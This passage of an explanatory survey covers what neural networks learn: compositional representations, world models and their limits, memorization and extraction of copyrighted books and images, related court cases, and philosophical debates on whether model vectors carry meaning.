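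The researchers tested whether the model builds combinations such as "scientist as subject" from reusable parts or has a separate, unrelated vector for each. They fitted the formula with some combinations left out, then used it to predict the missing vectors. This worked well for every task except arithmetic, so the model seems to build most combinations from reusable parts. These vectors capture more than which words occur together, because the same two words contribute differently depending on their roles.

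The researchers had to choose the possible roles in advance, and the tests used simple sentences and short problems. The formula describes the activations but not how the layers produce them, and it does not guarantee that a model itself can handle new combinations. The paper notes that networks often fail when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar role, perhaps because they learn well-organized vectors only for combinations that appeared in training. It concludes that networks approximate systems of symbols without fully implementing them.

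Models can also find the right item in a text in more than one way. After "Ann likes jam and Ben likes tea", a model might find Ben's drink by its position in the list, by its link to the name "Ben" or by a more direct pointer to "tea". *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) builds on earlier work that identified these three mechanisms, and notes that a model may use different ones for different examples. Position works for neat lists but is less reliable for tracking who likes what.

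### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

A model can predict well even if its representation of the situation is incoherent. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models almost always chose legal turns. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of them physically impossible. Some of the models also did much worse when a detour forced them off the planned route.

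The Othello experiments changed one square at a time and looked at the next move. Reconstructing a map is a stricter test because many answers must agree with one another. A network might pass the first test and fail the second if its representation is good enough near the routes it was trained on but inconsistent elsewhere.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, and it accurately predicted orbits that were not in its training data. In Newton's theory, these orbits follow from a force that depends on the masses and falls to a quarter when the distance doubles. The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on a planet, but its predictions implied a law of gravitation that made no physical sense.

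They also trained the model on small new tasks and examined how it generalized to other cases. If it relied on Newtonian mechanics, it should have given similar answers for planets in the same physical state. It showed little tendency to do this.

Predicting an orbit does not require Newton's law. Kepler described the shapes of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them, and a network could similarly learn regularities in the planets' positions without representing forces. The experiments show that the network learned to predict orbits accurately from 10 million examples without learning the underlying law in a form it could readily apply to a new task. Its activations may still encode something useful about the orbits, such as the planets' speeds.

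Models can hold more than surface associations, but good prediction does not require an accurate model of the world. Othello may be an especially favorable case for learning one, because its board has only 64 squares, its rules are exact, and predicting legal moves depends directly on the position.

### What a new proof can reveal

A system can also succeed by producing something that nobody has written before. In early November 2026, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, as The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The system ran an unreleased Anthropic model. The theorem shows that, for certain yes-or-no questions, quantum computers cannot handle most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than ordinary computers need. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's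 two namesakes, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof checker Lean had certified the proof and that human experts had read and understood it.

Nobody had found a proof before, so the model cannot have copied one from its training text and must have combined what it had learned in a new way. This is strong evidence that a model can do more than repeat passages it has seen, but weaker evidence about how it works inside. It may have represented the mathematical objects and reasoned about them, tried many combinations of familiar steps and discarded those that failed, or done some of each. Lean checks only that each step follows from the ones before, so its check doesn't show which process produced the proof.

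The same is true of much simpler tasks. A table with 10,000 entries, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, would answer all of Kantamneni and Tegmark's addition problems correctly. GPT-J, which represents numbers as a helix, got only 80.5% of them right.

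## Training examples stored in the weights

The best way to test whether generative models store copies of individual training examples is to look for near-exact copies of long passages in their output. If a model reproduces a page of a novel that was not in the prompt, the wording must come from the weights.

### What counts as memorization

Both sides of the legal debate cite a definition by A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, which Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* quotes in full. A model has memorized a training example if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that example from the model, by whatever means. Two related terms describe what the model produces:

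- Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to generate the copy.
- Regurgitation is when the model generates the copy, whether or not the user wanted it.

Memorization is a property of the weights, so a model can have memorized a text even if nobody ever sees it output a copy. The definition excludes most of what a model learns from a text. Being able to name the capital of France, for example, doesn't count as memorization unless the model can also reproduce the wording of a particular source.

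Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that extracting training data from a model is evidence that the model memorized it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the method was too weak. They also note that researchers have rarely studied how often ordinary users run into regurgitated text.

### How probabilities can encode a page

A language model stores a memorized text in weights that determine a probability for every possible next token, not in a file that a program could open. At each point in the text, these probabilities are heavily concentrated on the token that comes next. Lemley and Cooper compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time.

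The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the text before it:

| Probability of each token | Probability of 50 tokens in a row |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.005 |
| 0.87 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.5 predicts the text well, but it would need about a quadrillion attempts to write the passage. At 0.99, it would usually write the passage within two attempts.

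Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorization without having the model generate text. They gave the model 50 tokens from a book and multiplied the probabilities it assigned to each of the 50 tokens that actually came next. They counted the passage as extracted if the result was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts.

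A good predictor might reach such a low threshold by luck, so they checked it on text the models could not have memorized. One check used a novel from 2025, which came out after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of its roughly 62,000 passages had a probability above 10⁻¹⁵, a trillionth of the threshold. Another used Phi 4, a model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. It reached the threshold in only four places in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, and those contained famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

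These checks matter because lawyers now cite such research in court. According to *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), they sometimes make claims without considering whether the evidence came from a valid procedure.

### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models with publicly available weights on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated ebooks. They picked half of the books at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated what share of the text fell within at least one extracted passage.

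The results for two novels show how much this share can vary. All three models had trained on both books:

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, probability of at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | Same book, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

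Results for most of the 200 books resembled those for *Sandman Slim*, an urban fantasy by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. But Llama 3.1 70B had also memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 49% of *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books. Similarly large models from DeepSeek and Alibaba had memorized about 4% and 6% of *The Alchemist*, respectively. Llama 3.1 70B's average extraction rate across random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%, which obscures such cases.

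These figures are lower bounds, since prompting with a longer excerpt often recovers more of the text. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the share recovered rose from about 12.5% with a 50-token excerpt to nearly 80% with 800 tokens. Even the longer prompts did not recover some parts of the books.

Recovering a book in pieces like this requires half of its text as prompts. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to extract the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B in a single run. They gave the model a few words from the first line and let it continue from its own output, using a search program to look for the most probable continuation. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program inserted the next chapter number. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting or between British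 and American spelling. Apart from the opening words and the chapter numbers, the model had generated all the text in the prompt itself, so the book must have come from the weights. Lemley and Cooper report that the same program produced hundreds of pages of *1984* from its first sentence.

The claim that models hold no copies is therefore false as a general statement, but it describes the same model's treatment of *Sandman Slim* quite well. The model had learned something about the novel without memorizing its wording. When the researchers prompted Llama with the first few sentences, it wrote new prose in a similar voice and named the narrator, James Stark, and his nickname, neither of which was in the prompt.

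### Commercial models

Companies put their models behind filters and train them to refuse some requests, so a commercial chatbot may not output a text even if the model has memorized it. *Extracting books from production language models* (January 2026) reported tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. The researchers extracted near-verbatim text from copyrighted books, sometimes in long portions, though not every attempt succeeded. They had to circumvent the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those on Gemini and Grok. All four models are now old, and the results do not show how much their successors have memorized.

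Further training can also reveal memorized text. Authors Alliance quotes a 2026 study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, in which Liu and colleagues trained three leading models further on novels by Haruki Murakami. Afterwards the models reproduced long passages by more than 30 other authors, in some cases over 80% of a book. Those passages were not in Murakami's novels, so the original weights must already have encoded them. The public does not use these altered versions, so the study is weak evidence of what an ordinary user would see.

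### Copies of pictures

Image models also memorize training examples. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered training images from Stable Diffusion. Another 2023 study, by Webster, identified 500 memorized examples, which researchers still use as a test set, according to *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). The model copies some of these exactly. For others, it reproduces most of the picture but varies some details, which is called template memorization. Exact copies are much rarer in newer models whose developers removed duplicates from the training data, so the 2026 paper looks for them only in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tests version 2.0 only for template memorization.

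Five hundred is tiny compared with the roughly two billion pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data, but nobody has checked them all. Copies can also be partial. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) cites research that distinguishes global memorization, of a whole picture, from local memorization, which affects only part of one and is harder to detect.

There is less evidence about later models. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) notes a shortage of confirmed examples of memorization even for SDXL, a larger successor to these models. To test their method on SDXL, the researchers had to create memorization by training it further on 51 of Webster's examples. So the lack of published counts for current image generators is not evidence that they contain no copies.

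Current systems can produce a recognizable copy of the *Mona Lisa* on request, as Authors Alliance found with Gemini and ChatGPT. Memorization is the most likely explanation, given how many reproductions are online. But some image systems can search the web before generating an image, so the copy alone does not prove memorization.

### When the output is short or follows rules

It is harder to tell whether a model has memorized code than whether it has memorized a novel, because there are often only a few sensible ways to write a short program. A model may produce the same code as a training example by solving the same problem. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tried to distinguish memorization from learning by making small changes to the prompt that a person would ignore. As the changes increase, performance should drop suddenly if the model relies on a memorized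 example, but gradually if it has learned a general method. In their illustration, GPT-4o's completions of a Shakespeare poem got worse abruptly, while its completions of a BBC text too recent to be in its training data got worse gradually.

Djiré and colleagues tested eight code models. Sensitivity reached 0.8 for StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems it had been trained on. Alibaba's Qwen model stayed below 0.4 on most tests. Every model scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws that researchers had suspected models of memorizing. They acknowledge that a model could also show high sensitivity because it never learned the general method and so fails when the problem changes slightly. The test is therefore better at ruling out memorization than at proving it.

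### Why one book and not another

Duplication is the best-established cause of memorization. Each time a passage recurs in the training data, training again raises the probability of the same continuations. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested, which came from several companies, had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*. Those parts contain quotations that are widely reproduced online. Models also memorize copyright notices, which hardly change from book to book. Duplication probably also makes models more likely to memorize bestsellers, because websites quote and copy them.

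Larger models usually memorize more. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of Coates's book, while the version with 8 billion weights had memorized far less. But Pythia 12B reproduced slightly more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B did at the 50% threshold, though both reproduced very little of it. Capacity has a similar effect in image models. When developers train one further by adding a small set of adjustable weights, memorization increases with the size of that set.

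Experiments by Bonnaire and colleagues show the effect of training time most clearly. Copies of faces appeared only late in training, and later still when there were more faces. The evidence for language models is less direct. Llama 3 models memorized more of the tested books than Llama 2 models of similar size, and those memorized more than Llama 1, but the versions differ in more than the length of training. Sag writes in *The Fallacy of Compression* that when a text appears in training can also matter, but that beyond generalities like these, nobody can predict which works a model will retain word for word.

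A rough calculation shows why a model cannot retain all its training examples. Lemley and Cooper cite an estimate by Morris and colleagues that models in the GPT family can memorize about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could memorize 252 billion bits, or about 0.016 bits for each of the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3. Recording a text exactly takes one bit per token even if the model already predicts each token with a probability of 0.5, so at one bit per token the model could hold less than 2% of its training text. The estimate comes from small models in special conditions, and Lemley and Cooper warn against applying it generally. Measurements of the share of training data that language models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model and the method.

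### "Patterns" and "compression"

More than a hundred copyright lawsuits over generative AI are pending, and both sides describe what weights contain in simple terms. In a case brought by music publishers, Anthropic's lawyers wrote of "statistical correlations", and court decisions have used "relationships" and "patterns". Lemley and Cooper say this kind of description "isn't wrong" but call it "a very high-level gloss". It leaves out that a learned pattern can be so specific that it fits only one text.

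Plaintiffs often describe models as collections of copies. *The New York Times* alleges that OpenAI's models embody many unauthorized copies of its articles. The music publishers quote a statement in an internal Anthropic report that models like Claude "memorize A LOT, like a LOT". Neither statement identifies which works a particular model has memorized.

"Compression" is a more precise term, at least to computer scientists. With a suitable code, a program needs −log₂(p) bits to record a token that a model predicted with probability *p*. Fifty tokens each predicted with probability 0.5 take 50 bits in total, while fifty at 0.99 take less than one bit. Any model that predicts text well can therefore be used to compress it. A memorized passage needs almost no additional bits because the weights already contain the information.

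A model is still not an archive of its training data. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, said in 2022 that Stable Diffusion had compressed two billion images into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, about enough for one or two letters of text. A few images can take up much more space than that, but the file cannot hold usable copies of all two billion.

Sag accepts that "compression" is technically accurate but calls it "thoroughly misleading" for anyone who thinks of MP3s and JPEGs. An MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of detail from every song by preset rules, and the result sounds like the original. A language model retains material unevenly, and it is hard to predict what it will retain. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by book authors, the plaintiffs' side compared training to compressing a file and concluded that the model just repeats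 its training data. Sag objects that showing a model memorized one work does not prove it memorized the others.

In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang popularized the comparison by calling ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web". Lemley and Cooper quote Cooper and Grimmelmann's correction that some parts of the JPEG are not blurry. Llama 3.1 70B retains *Harry Potter* almost perfectly, but little of *Sandman Slim* except a name and a tone of voice.

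In reply to Sag, Lemley and Cooper argue that a poor everyday analogy does not make the technical claim less true. Both sides say that memorization varies from work to work, so they hardly disagree about the facts. Sag's worry about how judges will hear the word is reasonable, but a judge could also misunderstand "patterns" to mean that nothing in the weights corresponds to a particular book.

### Whether the user supplies the copy

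In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026), Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues accept that weights encode information about training data but deny that extraction proves a model holds a copy. They argue that the user contributes a great deal by choosing the prompt, often with the original text at hand. They compare extraction to reconstructing pictures from brain scans. The scans contain information about what a person saw, but a separate program, trained on other pictures, fills in what is missing, so nobody would conclude that the brain contains a copy of the picture.

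Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction involves no separate program of this kind, because the model under study generates the text itself. The tests on unseen books support them, since prompts of the same length did not make the models reproduce those books. The prompts alone therefore cannot explain the results for memorized books. The objection is stronger for a passage that comes out once in a thousand attempts, because a user would need the original to recognize which attempt was right.

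On the legal question, the two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy in a model only if it is straightforward to extract the work. They regard *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B as such a case. If a work appears only after thousands of attempts, they think the model contains ingredients and not a copy, even though a computer scientist would still call the work memorized. (Lemley has represented Meta, Stability AI and Anthropic in copyright cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

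### Munich and London

In November 2025, two European courts reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. In Munich, the music rights organization GEMA had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. The regional court found that the lyrics were in the model as well as in its answers, and that memorization therefore created a copy under EU copyright law. The case is under appeal, according to Lemley and Cooper.

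Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion in London, where the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. According to the judgment, the weights do not directly store the pixel values of training images, and any single image can change them only slightly. This fairly describes most training images, though those recovered in 2023 are exceptions. Getty got the model to reproduce its trademark by using prompts that imitated its captions, but this is poor evidence that the model memorized any one picture, because the mark appears on a great many of them.

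Both courts could be right about the works before them, because the cases involved different models, media and evidence, and a model can contain one work and not another. But the courts treated different things as decisive. The Munich court asked whether the lyrics could be recovered, while in the passage from London, the court emphasized the form in which the weights hold information.

The Munich court confirmed its approach at the end of July 2026, when it ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno in a case about six well-known German songs, as The Munich Eye's *Munich Court Rules Against Suno in AI Music Copyright Dispute with GEMA* reported. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), from a journalists' union, says that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file and counted memorization in the model as a reproduction in itself. In England,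 Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, but the appeal will leave some issues open, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

American courts have not yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. They have rejected the broader argument that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, which one judge called "nonsensical". Whether a model contains a copy matters most when anyone can download it, because if Llama 3.1 70B legally contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy.

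## Whether vectors learned from data carry meaning

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks whether a language model's vectors are about things in the world, or whether only the people who read the model's output give them meaning. The question arises because language models mostly write sentences that no author has written. When a photocopier reproduces a page of *Harry Potter*, the page's meaning comes from its author, so nobody wonders whether the photocopier's internal states mean anything.

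The word "red" is a good test case because a model trained only on text has no visual input. Its vector for "red" reflects the words that occur around it, such as "blood", "tomato" and "stop".

### The octopus and the parrot

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that such a model cannot learn what words mean. They imagined two castaways on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of the castaways. It may chat convincingly, but it has never seen anything on land. If it had to pick out a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" would not help. The argument has three premises:

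1. A language model learns only from form, meaning the words and the order in which they occur.
2. Meaning is a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to convey.
3. Form alone does not determine that relation.

It follows that training on form alone cannot teach a model what words mean.

Colors illustrate the third premise. Suppose texts recorded only which colors resemble each other, with red next to orange, orange next to yellow and so on around the color wheel. The texts would fit just as well if "red" meant green and every other color word also shifted half a turn around the wheel. Real texts are less symmetrical because they also include statements that tomatoes are red and grass is green. But "tomato" and "grass" are words too, so the octopus still could not pick the red berry from a pile unless something connected at least some of its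 words to things.

Bender and Koller also expected the octopus's deception to fail when a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This is evidence against the prediction about behavior, but it doesn't refute the third premise, because a system can talk well about coconuts and still be unable to pick one out.

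Critics of language models took the phrase "stochastic parrots" from a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, summarize the critics' argument that training on sequence prediction gives a model no access to the intentions of the people who wrote the text, so the model produces language without intending anything. On this view, a model that writes "the light is red" isn't warning anyone, and the reader infers the warning.

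Piantadosi and Hill reply that language models, unlike parrots, have rich internal states that cause what they write, and that they probably plan in some form. Later experiments on rhyme in Claude support the claim about planning, but preparing for a rhyme word such as "rabbit" is still far from wanting to tell somebody something.

### Meaning as relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject the second premise. "Perpetual motion machine" means something, though no such machine can exist. "Morning star" and "evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once thought they were different objects. Ordinary terms are also a problem for the premise. A country could have postage stamps that are made of glass, larger than a house, or only online. People who know the term would accept all of these as stamps, even if they had never considered them before. They know roughly that a stamp is something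 you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered.

According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning mainly from its relations to other concepts. On this view, whether a model has meanings depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Researchers have to examine those states to find out, because they cannot tell from the model's training data and design.

Models trained on text learn some of the relations between "red" and other colors. Piantadosi and Hill cite a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, who found that a model trained on text recovers the main geometry of color space. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, the numerical codes for some color names and asked for the codes of others. GPT-3 did well, but it had probably seen some of the answers, because web pages often list color names next to their codes.

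A text-only model would therefore have part of the meaning of "red" but not the part that involves how red looks. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to the word "water", which had a meaning before anyone knew that water is H₂O and gained a richer one afterwards.

The color wheel remains a problem for a theory based only on relations among words, because two speakers could relate all their color words in the same way and still apply "red" to different things. Piantadosi and Hill allow for this by treating reference as an optional part of a concept's role, which matters for some concepts and not for others. Reference clearly matters for "red", and they agree with Bender and Koller that the model lacks it for that word. They disagree about whether the relations the model does learn should be called meaning.

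### What could connect a vector to red things

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that meaning requires a connection to the world, but they argue that a model doesn't need sensory input to have one. Drawing on philosophical theories of how brains represent things, they require a state to carry information about something in the world and to exist because carrying that information was useful. Neurons that detect edges meet both conditions, since evolution favored them for responding to actual edges.

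A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly. People see red tomatoes and write about them, so the text carries information about tomatoes. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have written, and their statements are still about uranium.

The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a task about text. But developers also train chatbots to give accurate answers. If this training penalizes the model for describing ripe tomatoes as blue, it favors internal states that carry correct information about the color of tomatoes. Those states then have the function of tracking a fact about the world, and the model can get that fact wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as Othello.

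On this account, matching structure is not enough for reference. Suppose an untrained model had, by coincidence, exactly the same weights as a trained one. Its vectors for color words would have the same geometry and it would write the same sentences, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its vectors would refer to nothing, because no training had selected them for anything. Adding a camera would not be enough either, since a model that receives pixels may represent only patterns in pixels.

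In a later summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model differs substantially from animals in depending completely on human intermediaries. Wolfgang Stegemann goes further in a comment below the post, arguing that the meaning comes from people because they write the training text, set the targets and interpret the results. He adds that a thermometer also tracks temperature without understanding it. The thermometer example is a good objection to the idea that a model understands red, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly make no claim about understanding. They claim only that a state can be about something, regardless of who set up the connection. Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, also considers the problem unsolved.

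Others put less weight on the model's own training history. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that models may inherit reference from the community whose texts they learn from. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because others have passed the name down. Similarly, someone blind from birth can use the word "red" to refer to the color. The paper also describes a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some nontrivial sense.

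### Do text and image models agree?

If separate models learn the same arrangement from text and from photos, that arrangement is probably not a quirk of language. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that this happens. According to their Platonic Representation Hypothesis, networks converge toward a shared representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, whether the data are texts, pictures or sounds. (CLIP is not evidence for this, because its training explicitly brings text and image vectors together.)

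Two models' vectors cannot be compared entry by entry, since the models may have different numbers of dimensions and their axes have no shared meaning. Researchers instead give one model a set of pictures and the other the matching captions, and compare how each model arranges the set. They commonly use three measures:

- Mutual nearest neighbors is the share of each item's *k* closest neighbors that both models have in common. If the two pictures closest to a fox show a wolf and a dog, while the two closest captions describe a wolf and a snowfield, the score for the fox is 1/2.
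- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances between all pairs of items in each model and measures how well the two rankings agree.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA), in its linear form, subtracts the average vector in each model, makes a table of the dot products between all items, and takes the cosine similarity of the two tables.

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each item's 10 nearest neighbors (*k* = 10). Stronger language models shared more neighbors with the vision model DINOv2, but the overlap was small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 between DINOv2 and a small language model on the same data, which is between one and two shared neighbors out of ten on average, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

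### Translation without a dictionary

In 2025, Jha and colleagues translated between the embedding spaces of different text models without any paired examples. Their method relies on cycle consistency: a vector translated from space A to space B and back should end up where it started. Any reversible scrambling would pass this test, so the translated vectors, taken together, must also be distributed like the real vectors in space B.

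The method can work only if the arrangement is irregular enough. In the earlier example, the four seasons formed the corners of a square. A second model might also arrange them in a square, but rotation and reflection can align the two squares in eight ways, and only one matches all four seasons correctly. More generally, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) notes that success without pairs also depends on whether each space alone contains enough information to identify the match. The octopus faced the same difficulty with the color wheel. Where the spaces are irregular enough, structure alone can reveal which vector corresponds to which.

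Koepke and colleagues caution that studies matching models that were not trained together, including some that matched images with text, worked in restricted settings and do not scale to realistic collections of images and text.

### Two problems with the measurements

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. In the extreme case of only two items, subtracting the average leaves two opposite vectors in any model, so both models' tables of dot products have the same form and CKA gives a perfect score of 1. Scores are also inflated when the vectors have far more dimensions than there are items. Random vectors are then nearly perpendicular, so both tables contain little except each item's dot product with itself, and they look alike. Deeper models also have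 an advantage because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, and more layers give more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed, then

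corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if *s* is below τ. A raw score of 0.4 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.2.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that the models' representations are becoming more alike in which items are neighbors, but not in how far apart the items are.

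Koepke and colleagues doubt that even shared neighbors show much. In a set of 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a car may be the only other car, so both models choose it. They enlarged the set to 15 million items, where a vision model might pick a car photographed from the same angle while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The score for *k* = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means that less than one neighbor in a hundred was shared. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement.

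The overlap stayed stable when *k* grew with the set so that the neighbors always made up 1% of the items. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 are also about 1%, so the agreement that Huh and Gröger each found concerned broad categories. For example, different models all place cars near other cars, but they arrange the cars differently within that group.

Short captions leave out much of what a picture shows, but this only partly explains why text and image models agree less than two vision models do. More detailed captions increased agreement up to about 100 to 250 words, with little gain beyond that. With these captions, text and image models reached 51% to 58% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by RSA, and 83% to 92% when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items. Koepke and colleagues also found that among newer language models, better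 scores on reasoning benchmarks no longer come with the predicted increase in similarity to the vision model DINOv2.

### What agreement would establish

The agreement about broad categories is good evidence that text and pictures share some structure, and that models can learn it from either. Snow and skis occur together on mountains, so they also occur together in photos and in sentences. But part of the agreement could come from how networks learn. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes a theoretical result that, in a simple type of network, the usual training method favors matching arrangements even though most of the lowest-error solutions do not match.

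Closer agreement would not show that the vectors refer to anything. In the tests with captions, the researchers know which caption belongs to which picture, but neither model has that information. Translating between the models' vectors without paired examples can sometimes recover the matches, but this still connects vectors only to other vectors. Piantadosi and Hill would count the shared relations as a shared part of meaning. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the model that has the right weights by coincidence would pass all these tests and still refer to nothing.

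Agreement between models' internal representations is also a poor guide to how much the models understand. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which models behaved alike although their representations did not match, so a low agreement score does not mean that one model understands less than the other.

### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every point, whether or not anybody has found that description. Patterns in this sense need not be superficial, although people who say that models learn "only patterns" usually imply that they are. *Geometry Matters* illustrates Dennett's definition with six checkerboard pictures that contain increasing amounts of noise. Each takes up 65 kilobytes uncompressed. Compression reduces the cleanest to 1 kilobyte and the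 middle ones to between 19 and 58, but the noisiest still takes up 65. A pattern can therefore be real even if it is imperfect.

A shorter description can also reduce the computation needed for prediction. One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. A "glider" is a group of five cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. To predict where it will be after 400 steps, you can calculate every cell 400 times or, if nothing is in its way, move the glider 100 squares diagonally. Dennett argued that beliefs and desires are real in a similar sense, because they let people predict one another's behavior without tracking every neuron.

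By this standard, the tendency of "coffee" to occur near "cup" is a pattern. So is Newton's law of gravitation, which replaces long tables of planetary positions with one short formula, and so is a rule for adding two-digit numbers, which is much shorter than a table of all the sums. A model that has learned a pattern may therefore have learned something as shallow as a word association or as deep as a law of physics.
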